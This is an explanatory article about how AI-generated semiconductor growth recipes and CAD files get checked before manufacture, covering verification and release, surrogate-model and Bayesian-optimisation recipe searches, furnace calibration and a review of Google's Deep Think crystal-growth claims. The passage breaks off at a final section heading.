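# Checking AI-designed semiconductor growth recipes and sketch-to-CAD models before manufacture

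## What AI now supplies to furnaces and machine shops, and what checking it means

On 12 February 2026 the technology site 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google had upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini AI model for hard problems in science and engineering. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, includes two uses that end in a physical object. The Wang Lab at Duke University, which is looking for new semiconductor materials, used the model to design a recipe for growing thin films larger than 100 micrometres. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan can also give the model a drawing, and it works out the shape and generates a file for a 3D printer.

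AI-designed growth recipes and CAD models are both instructions. A recipe lists all the settings and materials for one growth run, such as temperatures, times, gas flows and source amounts. A computer-aided design (CAD) model describes a part's geometry in a form that engineers use for analysis and manufacture. Turning either one into a working product takes several steps. A person checks the work at some of these steps and a program checks it at others, but a few steps have no check.

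### One film-growth run

Molybdenum disulphide is a semiconductor that forms sheets three atoms thick. Laboratories often grow it by chemical vapour deposition (CVD), in which gases or vapours react on a heated surface and leave a solid film. *Oxygen as a dual function regulator in MoS2 CVD synthesis* (2026) gives the settings for one such run.

The furnace has three zones. The first holds sulphur at 200 °C, the second holds molybdenum trioxide at 530 °C, and the third holds an oxide-coated silicon wafer at 750 °C. Argon carries the sulphur vapour at 50 sccm (standard cubic centimetres per minute), while 50 sccm of nitrogen and 1 sccm of oxygen flow over the molybdenum source. Before heating, the operator twice pumps out the tube and refills it with argon, then flushes it for ten minutes. The zones take 30 minutes to reach temperature and stay there for ten minutes. Then the operator opens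 the furnace and cools it quickly under 200 sccm of argon.

Small details matter a lot in this recipe. The wafer stands upright so that the vapour reaches its whole height evenly. Oxygen, the subject of the paper, makes up about 1% of the gas. It helps the molybdenum source evaporate and alters the reaction. A draft recipe that left out the oxygen or laid the wafer flat would still look competent.

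### One bracket

As an imaginary example, an L-shaped bracket holds a small pump to a frame. It is 4 mm thick and has two 6 mm holes 40 mm apart. *New AI agent learns to use CAD to create 3D objects* (Chu, 2025) describes the usual process for such a part, in which an engineer turns a flat sketch into a 3D model, tests and refines it, and sends the final version to production. The engineer builds the shape in steps such as drawing a line, drawing a circle and extruding, which means pulling a flat outline into a solid. A parametric model keeps those steps and their named dimensions, so if the engineer changes the thickness from 4 mm to 5 mm, the software rebuilds the part.

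The software can export the finished shape in two forms. One is a boundary representation (B-rep), which describes the solid exactly by its faces, edges and corners, so each hole is a true cylinder. Companies usually exchange it as a STEP file, which can also hold tolerances. A tolerance is how far a dimension or shape may deviate from its stated value, such as ± 0.1 mm on the 40 mm distance between the holes. The software company STEP Tools (2015) shows a test file in which individual faces have their own tolerances for flatness, position and perpendicularity.

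A mesh file approximates the surface with triangles, which loses accuracy on curves. The Library of Congress' *STL (STereoLithography) File Format Family* describes STL, the most common format in 3D printing, which records the positions of each triangle's three corners and a direction pointing outwards. Suppose the software replaces the wall of a 6 mm hole with *n* flat strips whose edges lie on the true circle. The middle of each strip sits *r*(1 − cos(π/*n*)) inside the circle, where *r* is the radius. With 12 strips that is 0.10 mm, and the opening measures 5.80 mm across. With 48 strips the error falls to 0.006 mm.

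The STL format also has no standard place for the ±0.1 mm, the material or the steps that built the shape. A checker who receives only the mesh has to find that information elsewhere. Google's announcement does not name the format of the file Deep Think generates, so a user should check whether the file contains more than a surface.

### Who checks, and where

The table follows both chains from start to finish. It describes ordinary practice, and a careful laboratory or workshop will do more.

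| Step | Who usually checks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a film | The person who writes it | A target that does not suit the device |
| Recipe | A grower; a program, for format | A well-formed recipe with a wrong time or flow |
| Furnace run | A program, for machine settings and forbidden actions | A film of the wrong thickness |
| Crystal | A person or a program, at a microscope | A fault that the image does not show |
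| Device | A person or a program, with electrical tests | Slow failure in service |
| Sketch | Often nobody | A missing dimension |
| CAD model | A designer, on screen; a program, for geometry | A sound solid with a wrong dimension |
| Machine instructions | A program | A printable version of the wrong shape |
| Part | A person with measuring tools, or nobody | The wrong material |
| Assembly | The person who fits it | Heat, load or wear in use |

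The programs that generate the machine instructions have no information about the pump. For 3D printing, a slicing program cuts the mesh into layers and calculates the path of the print head. For machining, another program calculates the path of the cutting tool.

Programs do much of the checking in the middle of both chains, and they mostly check form. Under E170, a standard from the chip-equipment trade association SEMI, factory software compares a recipe with the stored copy just before it runs. This comparison detects changes to a recipe, but a bad recipe that nobody has altered still passes. On the CAD side, NIST (2018), the US standards institute, offers a program that tests whether a STEP file follows recommended practice for recording manufacturing information. An engineer still has to decide whether ±0.1 mm is the right tolerance for a pump bracket. According to the Library of Congress,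 gaps in a mesh's surface leave open outlines in the layers, which a printer cannot build. Repair programs can close the gaps, but closing them does not correct holes that are 42 mm apart instead of 40.

Some programs do examine the physical result. *Welcome Your New Lab Mate* (Tie, 2025) describes ATOMIC, a microscope system from Haozhe Wang's laboratory at Duke that uses OpenAI's ChatGPT and an image model from Meta. It analyses sheet-like materials as accurately as a trained graduate student, in a fraction of the time. *Zero-Shot Autonomous Microscopy* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that ATOMIC stays accurate when the image is out of focus or the exposure varies, and that it works on molybdenum disulphide, the film in the example above. However, an optical image cannot show how well a transistor made from that film will switch.

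### Verification, validation and release

Quality standards distinguish between "verified" and "validated", though people often use the words interchangeably. Electropedia's *verification* (2024), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines verification as confirmation, by objective evidence, that something meets its specified requirements. The evidence can come from an inspection, an alternative calculation or a review of documents, so an engineer can verify the bracket file before anyone makes the bracket.

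Validation requires more than verification. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Validation* entry, which reproduces the wording of an international standard, refers to the requirements of a specific intended use. A bracket with its holes 40.05 mm apart passes verification of that dimension, but validating it means showing that it can hold the hot, vibrating pump for as long as the machine requires. For the film, a measurement might verify that it is one layer thick across the wafer, and a working device would largely validate it.

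Release is the recorded decision that production may use a recipe or file. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Release* entry gives the broader definition from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management vocabulary: permission to proceed to the next stage of a process. The entry also warns that, with software and documents, "release" often means a version. "Release 3" of a bracket's CAD file may therefore be a file that nobody has approved. ISO published a fifth edition of the standard, *Quality management* (2026), in May 2026, so a contract that uses these terms should state which edition it follows.

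Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, points out that a language model samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different answers. Approving "the recipe the model gives for molybdenum disulphide" therefore doesn't identify a particular recipe. The release has to name one saved recipe, including its oxygen flow. If someone asks the model again, the answer is a new recipe and needs its own release.

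### How bad recipes and bad parts come to light

A bad recipe usually becomes apparent, though sometimes late. The wafer may come out bare or with a film of the wrong thickness, or the furnace may raise an alarm halfway through. Some growth gases are poisonous or catch fire in air, so a wrong setting can also hurt someone. The failure is costly when a film passes inspection but spoils the devices built on it. Yanguas-Gil warns that in chip processing, contamination or low yield can go undetected through several further steps.

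A bad part can fit, work and look right until it fails. On 18 March 2025 a Cozy Mk IV, an amateur-built light aircraft, lost engine power on final approach to Gloucestershire Airport in England. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, AAIB (2025), a plastic air induction elbow attached to the engine had softened and collapsed. TCT Magazine's *Light Aircraft Association to take two safety actions* reports that the owner bought the 3D-printed elbow at an airshow and understood that its plastic had a glass transition temperature of 105 °C, the point at which it starts to soften. The figure for the conventional glass-fibre part was 84 °C, so the printed one seemed safer. Tests on two samples gave glass transition temperatures of only 52.8 °C and 54.0 °C. The printed elbow also lacked a section of aluminium tube that supported the inlet of the original.

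The pilot escaped with minor injuries, but the aircraft was wrecked. The Light Aircraft Association, which oversees such aircraft, had never assessed the elbow because the parts list it received left the part out.

A sketch-to-print tool makes this kind of accident easier to cause, although AI was not involved in this one. Measuring the elbow would not have revealed that it was made of the wrong plastic, and neither would checking an STL file, because the format does not record the material.

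### Three degrees of automation

The chance that a person will stumble on a mistake depends on how far the AI's output travels before anyone has to handle it.

When the AI only advises, a person carries out every step. The model writes the recipe, and a grower reads it, loads the sources and sets the furnace. The Duke recipe, as Google describes it, seems to be an example. Working this way builds in some checking, since a grower who has to type in each temperature may well stop to question an odd one.

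When AI supplies a design file, a person only loads it. Someone sends a bracket to the printer and presses start, having seen a picture of it but perhaps none of its dimensions. VideoCAD, the MIT system that Chu describes, also produces a file, although it looks more autonomous because it operates the CAD program itself. Its developers trained it on more than 41,000 examples of people's CAD designs, replayed click by click, and it can turn a sketch into anything from a simple bracket to a house. The result is still a model on a screen, and someone must send it to a machine before anything is made.

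An agent that operates the equipment removes that pause. A language model issues commands in a fixed format, a surrounding program translates them into machine actions, and the model uses the results to select the next command. *Qumus* (2026) describes a robotic laboratory that takes a one-line request for a flake of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Without human input, the system checks its stock, peels fresh flakes if needed and searches until it finds a suitable one. The agent in *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (2026) runs electrical experiments on devices over many days, with a hardware safety layer that it cannot rewrite. Human experts still have to help develop the procedures for each new type of device.

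*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest record of who checked what. The researchers' agent, running on Anthropic's Claude models, wrote and started recipes on a sputtering machine, which deposits films by knocking atoms off solid targets. It had to make an X-ray mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nm thick, and the researchers set a 3% error limit beforehand. A validator checked the form of each recipe, and the control software blocked commands beyond the agent's permissions.

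The agent calculated each layer's deposition time by dividing its thickness by the deposition rate. About 5.38 nm of carbon, at the recorded rate of 0.0403 nm per second, needs 133.4 seconds. The recipe passed the validator with no findings, but the first two mirrors came out about 20% too thick per layer pair. The arithmetic was right, but carbon was depositing about 30% faster than the laboratory's records indicated. Only X-ray measurements of the finished mirrors revealed the error. People entered those measurements, and the agent could not alter them. After receiving them, the agent corrected its layer times, and the next two mirrors came within 2.26% and 0.79% of the target.

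In an earlier run, the operator forgot to load anything to coat. The machine carried out every step on an empty holder and finished normally because neither the agent nor the safety software could detect the omission. In another run, an out-of-date power reading kept the agent from detecting that the plasma had never lit. A researcher noticed and ordered the agent to stop.

Four scored mirrors from one chamber are a small sample, and Penkov owns the company that sells the control software. But the paper's list of 16 defects doesn't help the company, so the failures are more believable than a clean success would have been.

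People fixed the target, the materials and the pressure. The agent chose the layer times and valve settings. A fault paused the machine in five consecutive executions, and each time the agent decided to retry with no person involved. A furnace operator would once have made that decision at the machine. A release that covers only the text of the recipe does not cover these retry decisions.

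## Producing a crystal-growth recipe with AI

A CVD recipe for molybdenum disulphide (MoS2) contains about a dozen settings, and most of them affect more than one stage of the run. An AI system can choose their values in three ways. It can search for good values using a fast approximation of a furnace simulation, choose each new experiment based on the results so far, or draft the recipe from published work and a description of the laboratory's equipment.

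### What each setting controls

Take again the run with sulphur at 200 °C, molybdenum trioxide at 530 °C and the wafer at 750 °C. The mass of each powder determines how long the supply lasts, and its temperature determines how fast it evaporates. Small temperature errors matter because vapour pressure rises steeply:

p₂/p₁ = exp[(ΔH/R)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the vapour pressures at absolute temperatures T₁ and T₂, ΔH is the heat needed to evaporate one mole, and R is the gas constant. If ΔH is roughly 300 kJ per mole, warming the source from 530 °C to 540 °C raises its vapour pressure by about 74%.

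The sulphur vapour replaces the oxygen in the molybdenum trioxide. The overall reaction is 2MoO3 + 7S → 2MoS2 + 3SO2, so each molybdenum atom needs at least 3.5 sulphur atoms. Growers usually supply far more, since a shortage leaves partly converted oxide on the wafer. The half-hour of heating affects which vapour arrives first. If sulphur reaches the oxide powder too early, a crust of sulphide can form on the grains and slow their evaporation.

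The gas flows, which total 101 sccm in that run, carry the vapours to the wafer. Assuming a plausible tube diameter of 5 cm and atmospheric pressure, the gas would move through the 750 °C zone at about 19 cm a minute. Doubling the argon flow would bring the vapour to the wafer sooner, but it would also dilute the vapour and carry more of it past the wafer.

Next comes nucleation, the start of a crystal, when atoms settle on the wafer and form an island large enough to survive. For a round island one layer thick, with radius r, the energy of formation is

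ΔG = 2πrβ − πr²Δμ/Ω

where β is the energy cost per unit length of edge, Δμ is the energy gained when one unit of MoS2 joins from the vapour, and Ω is the area that unit covers. Islands smaller than r* = βΩ/Δμ tend to shrink, and larger ones tend to grow. A richer vapour raises Δμ and so reduces r*, which lets more islands survive. They soon meet and form a continuous film of many small crystals. A leaner vapour gives fewer crystals with more room to spread. Someone who asks for a "large" film therefore has to say whether that means wide crystals or wide coverage, because the two can call for opposite settings.

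During growth, the wafer temperature affects how far atoms move before they attach to an edge. Researchers at Rice University watched MoS2 crystals grow in real time and found that, of the conditions they tested, a high temperature and a low flow rate gave the largest average size. A longer holding time also gives wider crystals, until they run into each other or a second layer starts on top. A crystal that reaches 100 µm across in a ten-minute hold has widened by 10 µm a minute on average.

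Cooling stops the growth, but it can also damage the film. Hot MoS2 can lose sulphur atoms if there is no sulphur vapour around it, which leaves gaps in the crystal. The film and the wafer also shrink by different amounts as they cool, which strains the film. Fast cooling gives the sulphur less time to escape but can make the strain worse, so a recipe that says only "cool to room temperature" is incomplete without a cooling rate.

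### Searching a simulated furnace

Crystal growers can calculate much of this before they heat anything. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) divides the inside of a furnace into small cells and calculates the flow, temperature and concentration in each. One calculation can take hours, which makes it too slow for a search through thousands of recipes. A surrogate model, a fast statistical model trained on the results of the slow one, gets round this. The procedure is:

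1. Choose the settings that may vary and the range of each, then pick a few hundred combinations spread across those ranges.
2. Run the full simulation for every combination.
3. Train a model, often a neural network, to predict the simulated result from the settings. Test it on simulations kept out of the training.
4. Write a score for the result, such as fast growth with little variation across the crystal, and let an optimiser search for the settings with the best predicted score.
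5. Run the full simulation again at those settings, and then try them in the furnace.

The optimiser in step 4 is often a genetic algorithm. It starts with random recipes, keeps the highest-scoring ones, combines their settings, makes a few random changes and repeats the cycle.

An early example concerns silicon carbide, a semiconductor used in power electronics. It can grow on a seed crystal dipped into a hot silicon-based liquid containing dissolved carbon. In *High-speed prediction of computational fluid dynamics simulation in crystal growth*, Tsunooka and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on simulations of this process. The network predicted a result roughly ten million times as fast as a single simulation.

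If one simulation takes three hours, the surrogate takes about a millisecond. A genetic algorithm that tries 100,000 recipes would take 34 years with the simulation and less than two minutes with the surrogate. But the ten-million figure covers only the prediction. If the training set contains 500 simulations, running them one at a time still takes about two months.

In *Geometrical design of a crystal growth system guided by a machine learning algorithm*, Yu and colleagues (2021) later applied the same idea to the equipment, optimising many dimensions of a growth system at once. Changing the shape of a real furnace is slow and expensive, so a fast search is even more useful for furnace design than for temperatures and flows.

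The ten-million-fold speed-up does not make the answer more accurate than the simulation behind it. An optimiser also tends to find recipes that the surrogate scores too high, since a falsely high score looks the same as a truly high one, so step 5 goes back to the full simulation. Simulating the MoS2 run would be harder than simulating liquid flow alone, because the model would also need the evaporation rates of two powders and the reaction rates on the wafer.

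### Choosing the next experiment

Active learning uses results from the furnace instead of a simulation. A program fits a model to the experiments done so far and uses it to select the next ones. *Machine learning-guided synthesis of advanced inorganic materials* (2019) combined machine learning with CVD experiments. A 2026 study describes in much more detail how few experiments such a search may need.

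In *Data-knowledge dual-driven intelligent framework*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) grew rhenium diselenide, another semiconductor that forms atom-thin sheets. They wanted dendrites, crystals that branch like snowflakes and have many exposed edges, which may be useful in catalysis. They varied the rhenium source temperature (580–680 °C), the selenium temperature (220–300 °C), the concentration of the rhenium solution (0.025–0.15 moles per litre), the hydrogen flow (1–4 sccm) and the substrate (sapphire or magnesium oxide). Steps of 10 °C, 0.025 moles per litre and 1 sccm give 11 × 9 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 4,752 possible experiments. Each includes 20 minutes of growth, plus heating, natural cooling and measurement.

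The team began with 20 experiments and measured the fractal dimension of each crystal's outline, a number that is 1 for a smooth outline and approaches 2 as the branching gets denser. They then used Bayesian optimisation, which repeats two steps:

- A Gaussian process, the surrogate model in this method, predicts the result of every untried recipe along with an uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near recipes already tried and larger further away.
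- An acquisition function ranks the untried recipes. The one used here, max-value entropy search, favours experiments likely to reveal most about the best result that anyone could achieve.

The researchers grew crystals using the ten suggested recipes, added the results to the data and refitted the model. After four rounds, they had done 60 experiments in a week, covering about 1.3% of the grid. The median fractal dimension rose 18%, from 1.36 to 1.61, and the best crystal reached 1.71. The researchers describe the increase in the median as a 69.4% boost, which matches the rise of 0.25 divided by 0.36, the amount by which the starting median exceeded 1.

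Huang and colleagues also wanted a model that could supply a recipe for any chosen amount of branching. They trained XGBoost, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, and found where its predictions were worst. Nine more experiments in those areas raised the share of variation the model explained from 74% to 86%. That brought the total to 69 experiments, under 1.5% of the grid.

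The rhenium source temperature accounted for about half of the settings' combined influence on the model's predictions, and the solution concentration for 27%. The best temperature was about 620 °C. Crystals grew compact below 600 °C and branched above it. Because the rhenium solution was on the substrate, one temperature controlled both evaporation and growth, and the experiments cannot separate the two effects. The best selenium temperature and hydrogen flow depended on the other settings, so if an operator adjusts one of them to suit a different furnace, the rest of the recipe may no longer be the best choice.

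The paper's main text gives the preferred rhenium concentration as about 0.75 moles per litre, five times the highest value in the methods section. This is probably a typo for 0.075. If so, a person or language model that copied the figure from the main text would prepare a solution ten times too strong.

In that study people still grew and measured the crystals, but in a self-driving laboratory machines do those jobs too. University of Chicago's *Fully automated lab system learns to grow materials on its own* describes one that makes thin silver films by physical vapour deposition, in which heated metal evaporates and condenses on a surface. A researcher specifies the optical properties the film should have. A program then predicts the settings, a robot makes and measures the film, and the program uses the result to adjust the next attempt. The system hit its targets in 2.3 attempts on average,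 after exploring the full range of conditions in a few dozen runs.

The system starts each experiment by depositing a very thin calibration layer. Substrates and the traces of gas left in the vacuum chamber vary slightly, so a fixed recipe can give different films. Measuring the calibration layer lets the program adjust for that day's conditions before it makes the real film. The whole setup cost less than $100,000.

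But silver is a simple, well-understood material, and the robot can measure its optical properties quickly. Few laboratories have automated the growth of semiconductor films in the same way, partly because few commercial machines combine CVD with instruments for examining the film. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *First-ever autonomous material synthesis by pulsed laser deposition* describes work closer to the Duke problem, in which a system grew ultrathin films of tungsten diselenide, a relative of MoS2, by vaporising a solid target with a laser. The laboratory reports that exploration and synthesis were 10 to 100 times faster than before, but this figure does not measure the quality of the films.

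### Drafting a recipe with a language model

A language model can propose a recipe before anyone has run an experiment or a simulation. The user describes the film, the furnace, the available chemicals and any limits, such as a maximum temperature. The model draws on procedures in its training data or in papers it retrieves, and writes settings that fit the description. It, or a second model, may then criticise the draft and revise it. Google's AI Co-Scientist, introduced in February 2025, applied this method to research hypotheses, using several agents built on the Gemini model to generate, criticise and rank them.

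Much of the work is adapting published settings to different equipment. A laboratory might want to repeat the MoS2 run in a furnace with two heated zones instead of the original three. The model's recipe could place the sulphur just outside the first zone, where stray heat might bring it to 200 °C. The sulphur's distance from the zone then becomes a critical setting, but the published recipe has no value for it. The model has to supply an estimate, which will look as precise as the numbers taken from the paper.

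In an essay on AI agents in science, Google DeepMind acknowledges that models have learned much of what scientists have written down but lack the craft that people build through years of practice and failure. In crystal growth, some of that craft concerns details that a short methods section may leave out, such as the shape of the crucible. *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?* (2026), a systematic review that covers CVD growth of MoS2, cites a study of how crucible shape affects the flakes.

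Giving the model local measurements helps if they are correct. Penkov and colleagues gave their mirror-making agent calibration constants for the machine and judged its output against a human-written recipe that they withheld from it. One of those constants, the carbon deposition rate, was out of date, and better reasoning about the literature would not have corrected it.

Language models do worse when there is little literature to adapt. Discovered Materials, a company looking for heat-conducting insulators for chips, tested seven models on finding new materials in its *Material Discovery Bench*. All seven found candidates that looked stable in calculations, but only one candidate, proposed by GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible synthesis route. Inventing a material and planning its synthesis is much harder than adapting a recipe for MoS2, which laboratories have grown for over a decade.

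*Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studies BORA, a system that adds a language model's reasoning to Bayesian optimisation. The language model can contribute chemical knowledge when there are few results, while the statistical model tracks the experimental results. The paper compares five language models on two benchmark problems, not in a working furnace.

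### What Deep Think grew

Google has published two accounts of crystal growth with Deep Think that are easily mistaken for one result. The first, in February, announced the Duke films "larger than 100 μm". According to Google, these met a precise target that had been difficult to reach with previous methods.

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., August 2026) describes an extended version of Google's Co-Scientist that used Deep Think to adapt growth recipes to a laboratory's constraints in minutes. The laboratory then grew single layers of three semiconductors, MoS2, molybdenum diselenide (MoSe2) and tungsten disulphide (WS2), each in a single attempt.

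| | Google, February 2026 | Schmidgall, August 2026 (abstract) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Wang Lab, Duke University | Not named |
| Material | Thin films, composition not stated | Single layers of MoS2, MoSe2 and WS2 |
| Size | Larger than 100 µm | Not stated |
| Compared with | Unnamed "previous methods" | No other growth method |
| Growth runs | Not stated | A single attempt for each material |

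The two accounts may well describe the same collaboration. The model and the task match, and Haozhe Wang's laboratory at Duke studies atom-thin materials, including MoS2. Duke University's *Duke’s Semiconductor Game Changers* (2026), published three days before Google's announcement, profiles Wang as a pioneer of atomic-scale semiconductor manufacturing. But this doesn't establish that the February film was one of the three materials in the August paper, so there is no basis for applying the 100 µm figure to those materials.

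The 100 µm almost certainly refers to width. One layer of MoS2 is about 0.65 nm thick, so a film 100 µm thick would contain roughly 150,000 layers, far too many for a thin film. The width could be that of a single crystal, which takes sparse nucleation and steady growth, or that of a continuous film made of many crystals. It could also describe the largest example on the wafer or a typical one.

Without a baseline, it is hard to tell how impressive the result is. If the material was MoS2, 100 µm is far from a record. *Growth of Two-dimensional Compound Materials* (2020) cites a centimetre-scale single crystal of MoS2, one layer thick, grown on gold. The result would be more impressive if the material were less familiar or the furnace had never produced a crystal above 50 µm. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, repeats the Duke example but omits the size.

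The Japanese technology site TechFeed, summarising a report by The Decoder, writes that recipe development in the August result fell from days to minutes. People still had to load the samples by hand. The crystals made this way were smaller and less uniform than those from optimised recipes, so a laboratory that wanted the best film would still have to tune the recipe. The time is saved in planning, since heating, growth and cooling in the furnace take as long as before.

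"Single attempt" presumably means that the first furnace run for each material produced a single layer. This is useful to a laboratory that would otherwise spend several runs finding a starting point, but it doesn't show how often the same recipe would work again. According to TechFeed, Schmidgall said it was unknown whether the recipes would transfer to other laboratories. All three materials are also well studied, so the model had plenty of published recipes to adapt.

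Designing a way to make MXenes, a harder task in the same paper, went less smoothly. MXenes are sheets of metal carbide or nitride a few atoms thick, and chemists usually make them by etching a layered parent crystal with hazardous chemicals. Co-Scientist worked with a semi-automated CVD reactor to design a route from safer starting materials. TechFeed reports that this took 25 rounds of human feedback.

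The product consisted of stacked thin layers and shared key structural features with Ti3C2Tx, a well-known titanium carbide MXene. Schmidgall reports that the team has not yet confirmed the product's atomic structure. Many solids form thin layers, so the resemblance is not enough to identify the compound. Atomic-resolution images, diffraction patterns and chemical analysis would all have to match the expected structure to show that the recipe produces an MXene.

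An MXene can be grown from vapour. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) published a route to a different titanium carbide in the same month, in *Vapor-Phase Synthesis of Ti2CCl2 MXene*. They note that the field had made little progress since the first report of MXene growth by CVD on titanium foil, because how the material grows was poorly understood. A model drafting such a recipe has far less published work to draw on than for MoS2, which probably helps to explain why the MoS2 recipe took a single attempt and the MXene recipe took 25 rounds of feedback.

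## Judging whether a recipe will work in a particular furnace

Schmidgall did not know whether the August recipes would work in other laboratories, and anyone approving a recipe for a different furnace has the same problem. If the recipe comes with an accuracy figure, such as "within 1%", the approver has to find out what the developers compared to get it.

### Four errors between prediction and crystal

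Suppose a team trains a surrogate on simulations of furnace A, and a grower wants to use its best recipe in furnace B. For that recipe, let ŷ be the surrogate's prediction, s the result of the full simulation, a the average of many runs in furnace A, b the average of many runs in furnace B, and y the result of the next run in furnace B. Then

y − ŷ = (s − ŷ) + (a − s) + (b − a) + (y − b)

The brackets are, in order, the surrogate error, the simulation error, the furnace difference and the run-to-run variation. The formula always holds because s, a and b cancel out. In practice, nobody knows a or b exactly, and the instrument that measures the crystal adds its own error.

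The following numbers are invented, as an illustration:

| Stage | Growth rate (µm per hour) | Error added |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's prediction | 60.0 | |
| Full simulation | 60.3 | +0.3 |
| Average in furnace A | 57.0 | −3.3 |
| Average in furnace B | 52.0 | −5.0 |
| Next run in furnace B | 50.5 | −1.5 |

The surrogate's prediction is within 0.5% of the simulation's, but the crystal grows 16% more slowly than the surrogate predicted. A surrogate that matched the simulation exactly would have predicted 60.3, which is slightly further from the actual growth rate.

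Errors can also cancel, so one good match is weak evidence that the simulation is right. If furnace B averaged 62.0 instead of 52.0, the next run would give 60.5, within 1% of the prediction. But the simulation would still be 3.3 too high for furnace A, and the two furnaces would still differ by 5.0.

### Surrogates tested only against simulations

Many published accuracy figures measure only the surrogate error. In *Optimization of carbon transport and growth rates in top-seeded solution growth*, Tong, Han and colleagues (2024) simulated silicon carbide growing from a hot liquid. They trained and tested a neural network on 1,200 sets of simulated results, and it reproduced the simulation almost perfectly. An optimiser then found settings with a predicted growth rate of 236 µm per hour. They report no growth run, so the other three errors are unknown.

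The same limit applies to *Leveraging Transfer Learning to Overcome Data Limitations in Czochralski Crystal Growth* (Petkovic, Dropka and colleagues, 2025). In the Czochralski method, a grower slowly pulls a rotating crystal out of molten material. The researchers tried to reduce the data needed for a new material through transfer learning, which adapts a model trained where data are plentiful to a case where they are scarce. Data were plentiful for silicon, and the targets were germanium and gallium arsenide.

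Both the silicon data and the target data were simulated. The team ran 342 simulations for silicon and 120 for each of the other materials, varying 15 furnace dimensions and settings. The models predicted how far the boundary between crystal and melt bends, and the ratio of growth speed to temperature gradient, which affects the defects that form.

Transfer between materials helped in some cases. A neural network trained first on silicon and then on germanium had a 39% lower error for the boundary shape than one trained on germanium alone. For gallium arsenide, the reduction was 31%. But the same method raised the germanium error of LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, by 32%. Training a neural network on silicon and gallium arsenide together raised its boundary error by 53%. The worst result came from copying only the network's design choices from silicon to germanium, which raised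 the error in the growth ratio nearly twelvefold.

A transferred model therefore needs a test on target data it has not seen. Petkovic and colleagues suggest that their approach could also combine many simulations with a few real experiments. This combination would be more useful to a grower, but they did not test it.

A surrogate also copies any mistake in the simulation it is trained on, so it could match a faulty simulation to within 1% and still mispredict growth in the real furnace. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) examines the mistakes language models make when they help to simulate graphene growth on copper. Growth slows as graphene covers the copper, so the simulation has to multiply the growth rate by (1 − θ), where θ is the covered share of the surface. If this easily missed factor is left out, the simulated film keeps growing after the surface is full. The gas density also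 varies about fourfold along the furnace, so a simulation that treats it as constant gets the flow wrong.

### Calibrating a furnace that nobody can see into

Physical vapour transport (PVT) is the most common way to grow large silicon carbide crystals. An induction coil heats silicon carbide powder in a nearly closed graphite crucible to more than 2,000 °C. The powder turns to vapour, which moves to a cooler seed crystal and solidifies there. Strüber, Ihle and colleagues report in *Improvement of the Yield during Crystal Growth of SiC by PVT* that the process typically takes more than ten days.

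During that time the grower can usually adjust only the heating power and the gas pressure. Optical pyrometers estimate the temperature of the crucible's top and bottom from outside, using the glow of the hot surfaces. X-ray systems can image the growing crystal, but few growth facilities use them. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Multiphysics Modeling of the PVT Growth* (Ramadan, Hammer and colleagues, 2023) compares the furnace to a "black box". Growers therefore depend on simulation, as *Efficient thermal field optimization of PVT simulations for SiC single crystal growth* (2026) also points out.

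The simulation requires values for how well each furnace part conducts heat and electricity at growth temperature, and how strongly its surface radiates (its emissivity). Suppliers' data sheets often omit these values. Ramadan and colleagues tested how much such gaps matter by varying seven inputs within set limits, including the coil power from 12.5 to 13.5 kW, the coil's height by 10 mm and the graphite's emissivity from 0.7 to 0.9. The predicted seed temperature averaged 1,953 °C, with 95% of predictions between 1,915 and 1,991 °C.

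Coil power, frequency and coil height had the largest effects. A grower can measure all three without opening the crucible, so part of that 76 °C range is easy to remove. The properties of the hot parts are harder to determine, and they change with use.

Strüber and colleagues studied this change in the carbon insulation around the crucible. Heat makes the insulation's fibres denser and partly fuses them, so it conducts heat better. In 11 runs of about 100 hours with identical settings, the conductivity of the innermost insulation often rose by 25 ± 10%. In the team's simulations at a constant 16 kW, the top of the crucible reached 2,002 °C with new insulation, 1,980 °C with a 20% rise in conductivity, and 1,954 °C with a 50% rise.

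Calibration adjusts the uncertain properties until the simulation agrees with measurements. One common method looks for the values that minimise

Σ [(Tₖ − sₖ(θ))/σₖ]²

Here θ stands for all the unknown properties, Tₖ is the temperature measured at point k, sₖ(θ) is the simulated temperature there, and σₖ is the measurement uncertainty.

*Machine learning assisted calibration of PVT simulations for SiC crystal growth* (2024) describes a procedure for calibrating simulations of furnaces whose material properties differ from run to run. A surrogate model replaces the simulation, active learning selects the surrogate's training data, and sensitivity analysis identifies the properties that affect the result most. The researchers then fit the material properties and calculate the remaining uncertainty in them.

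The last step matters because readings from two pyrometers cannot determine a dozen unknown properties, and several combinations may fit equally well. Errors in the readings can also distort the fit. Strüber and colleagues put the typical pyrometer error at 10–20 °C, with occasional errors above 50 °C. A pyrometer that reads 22 °C too low gives the same reading as a 20% rise in the insulation's conductivity would. A model calibrated to that reading will represent sound insulation as worn and predict too low a seed temperature.

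Researchers can check the equations on a crystal that is easier to grow. *Czochralski growth of tin crystals as a multi-physical model experiment* (2023) describes experiments with tin, which melts at 232 °C, and recommends extensive measurements during growth. Such measurements can expose a faulty model of heat or stress, but they do not give the conductivity of a particular furnace's graphite felt at 2,000 °C.

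### One growth run behind two accuracy figures

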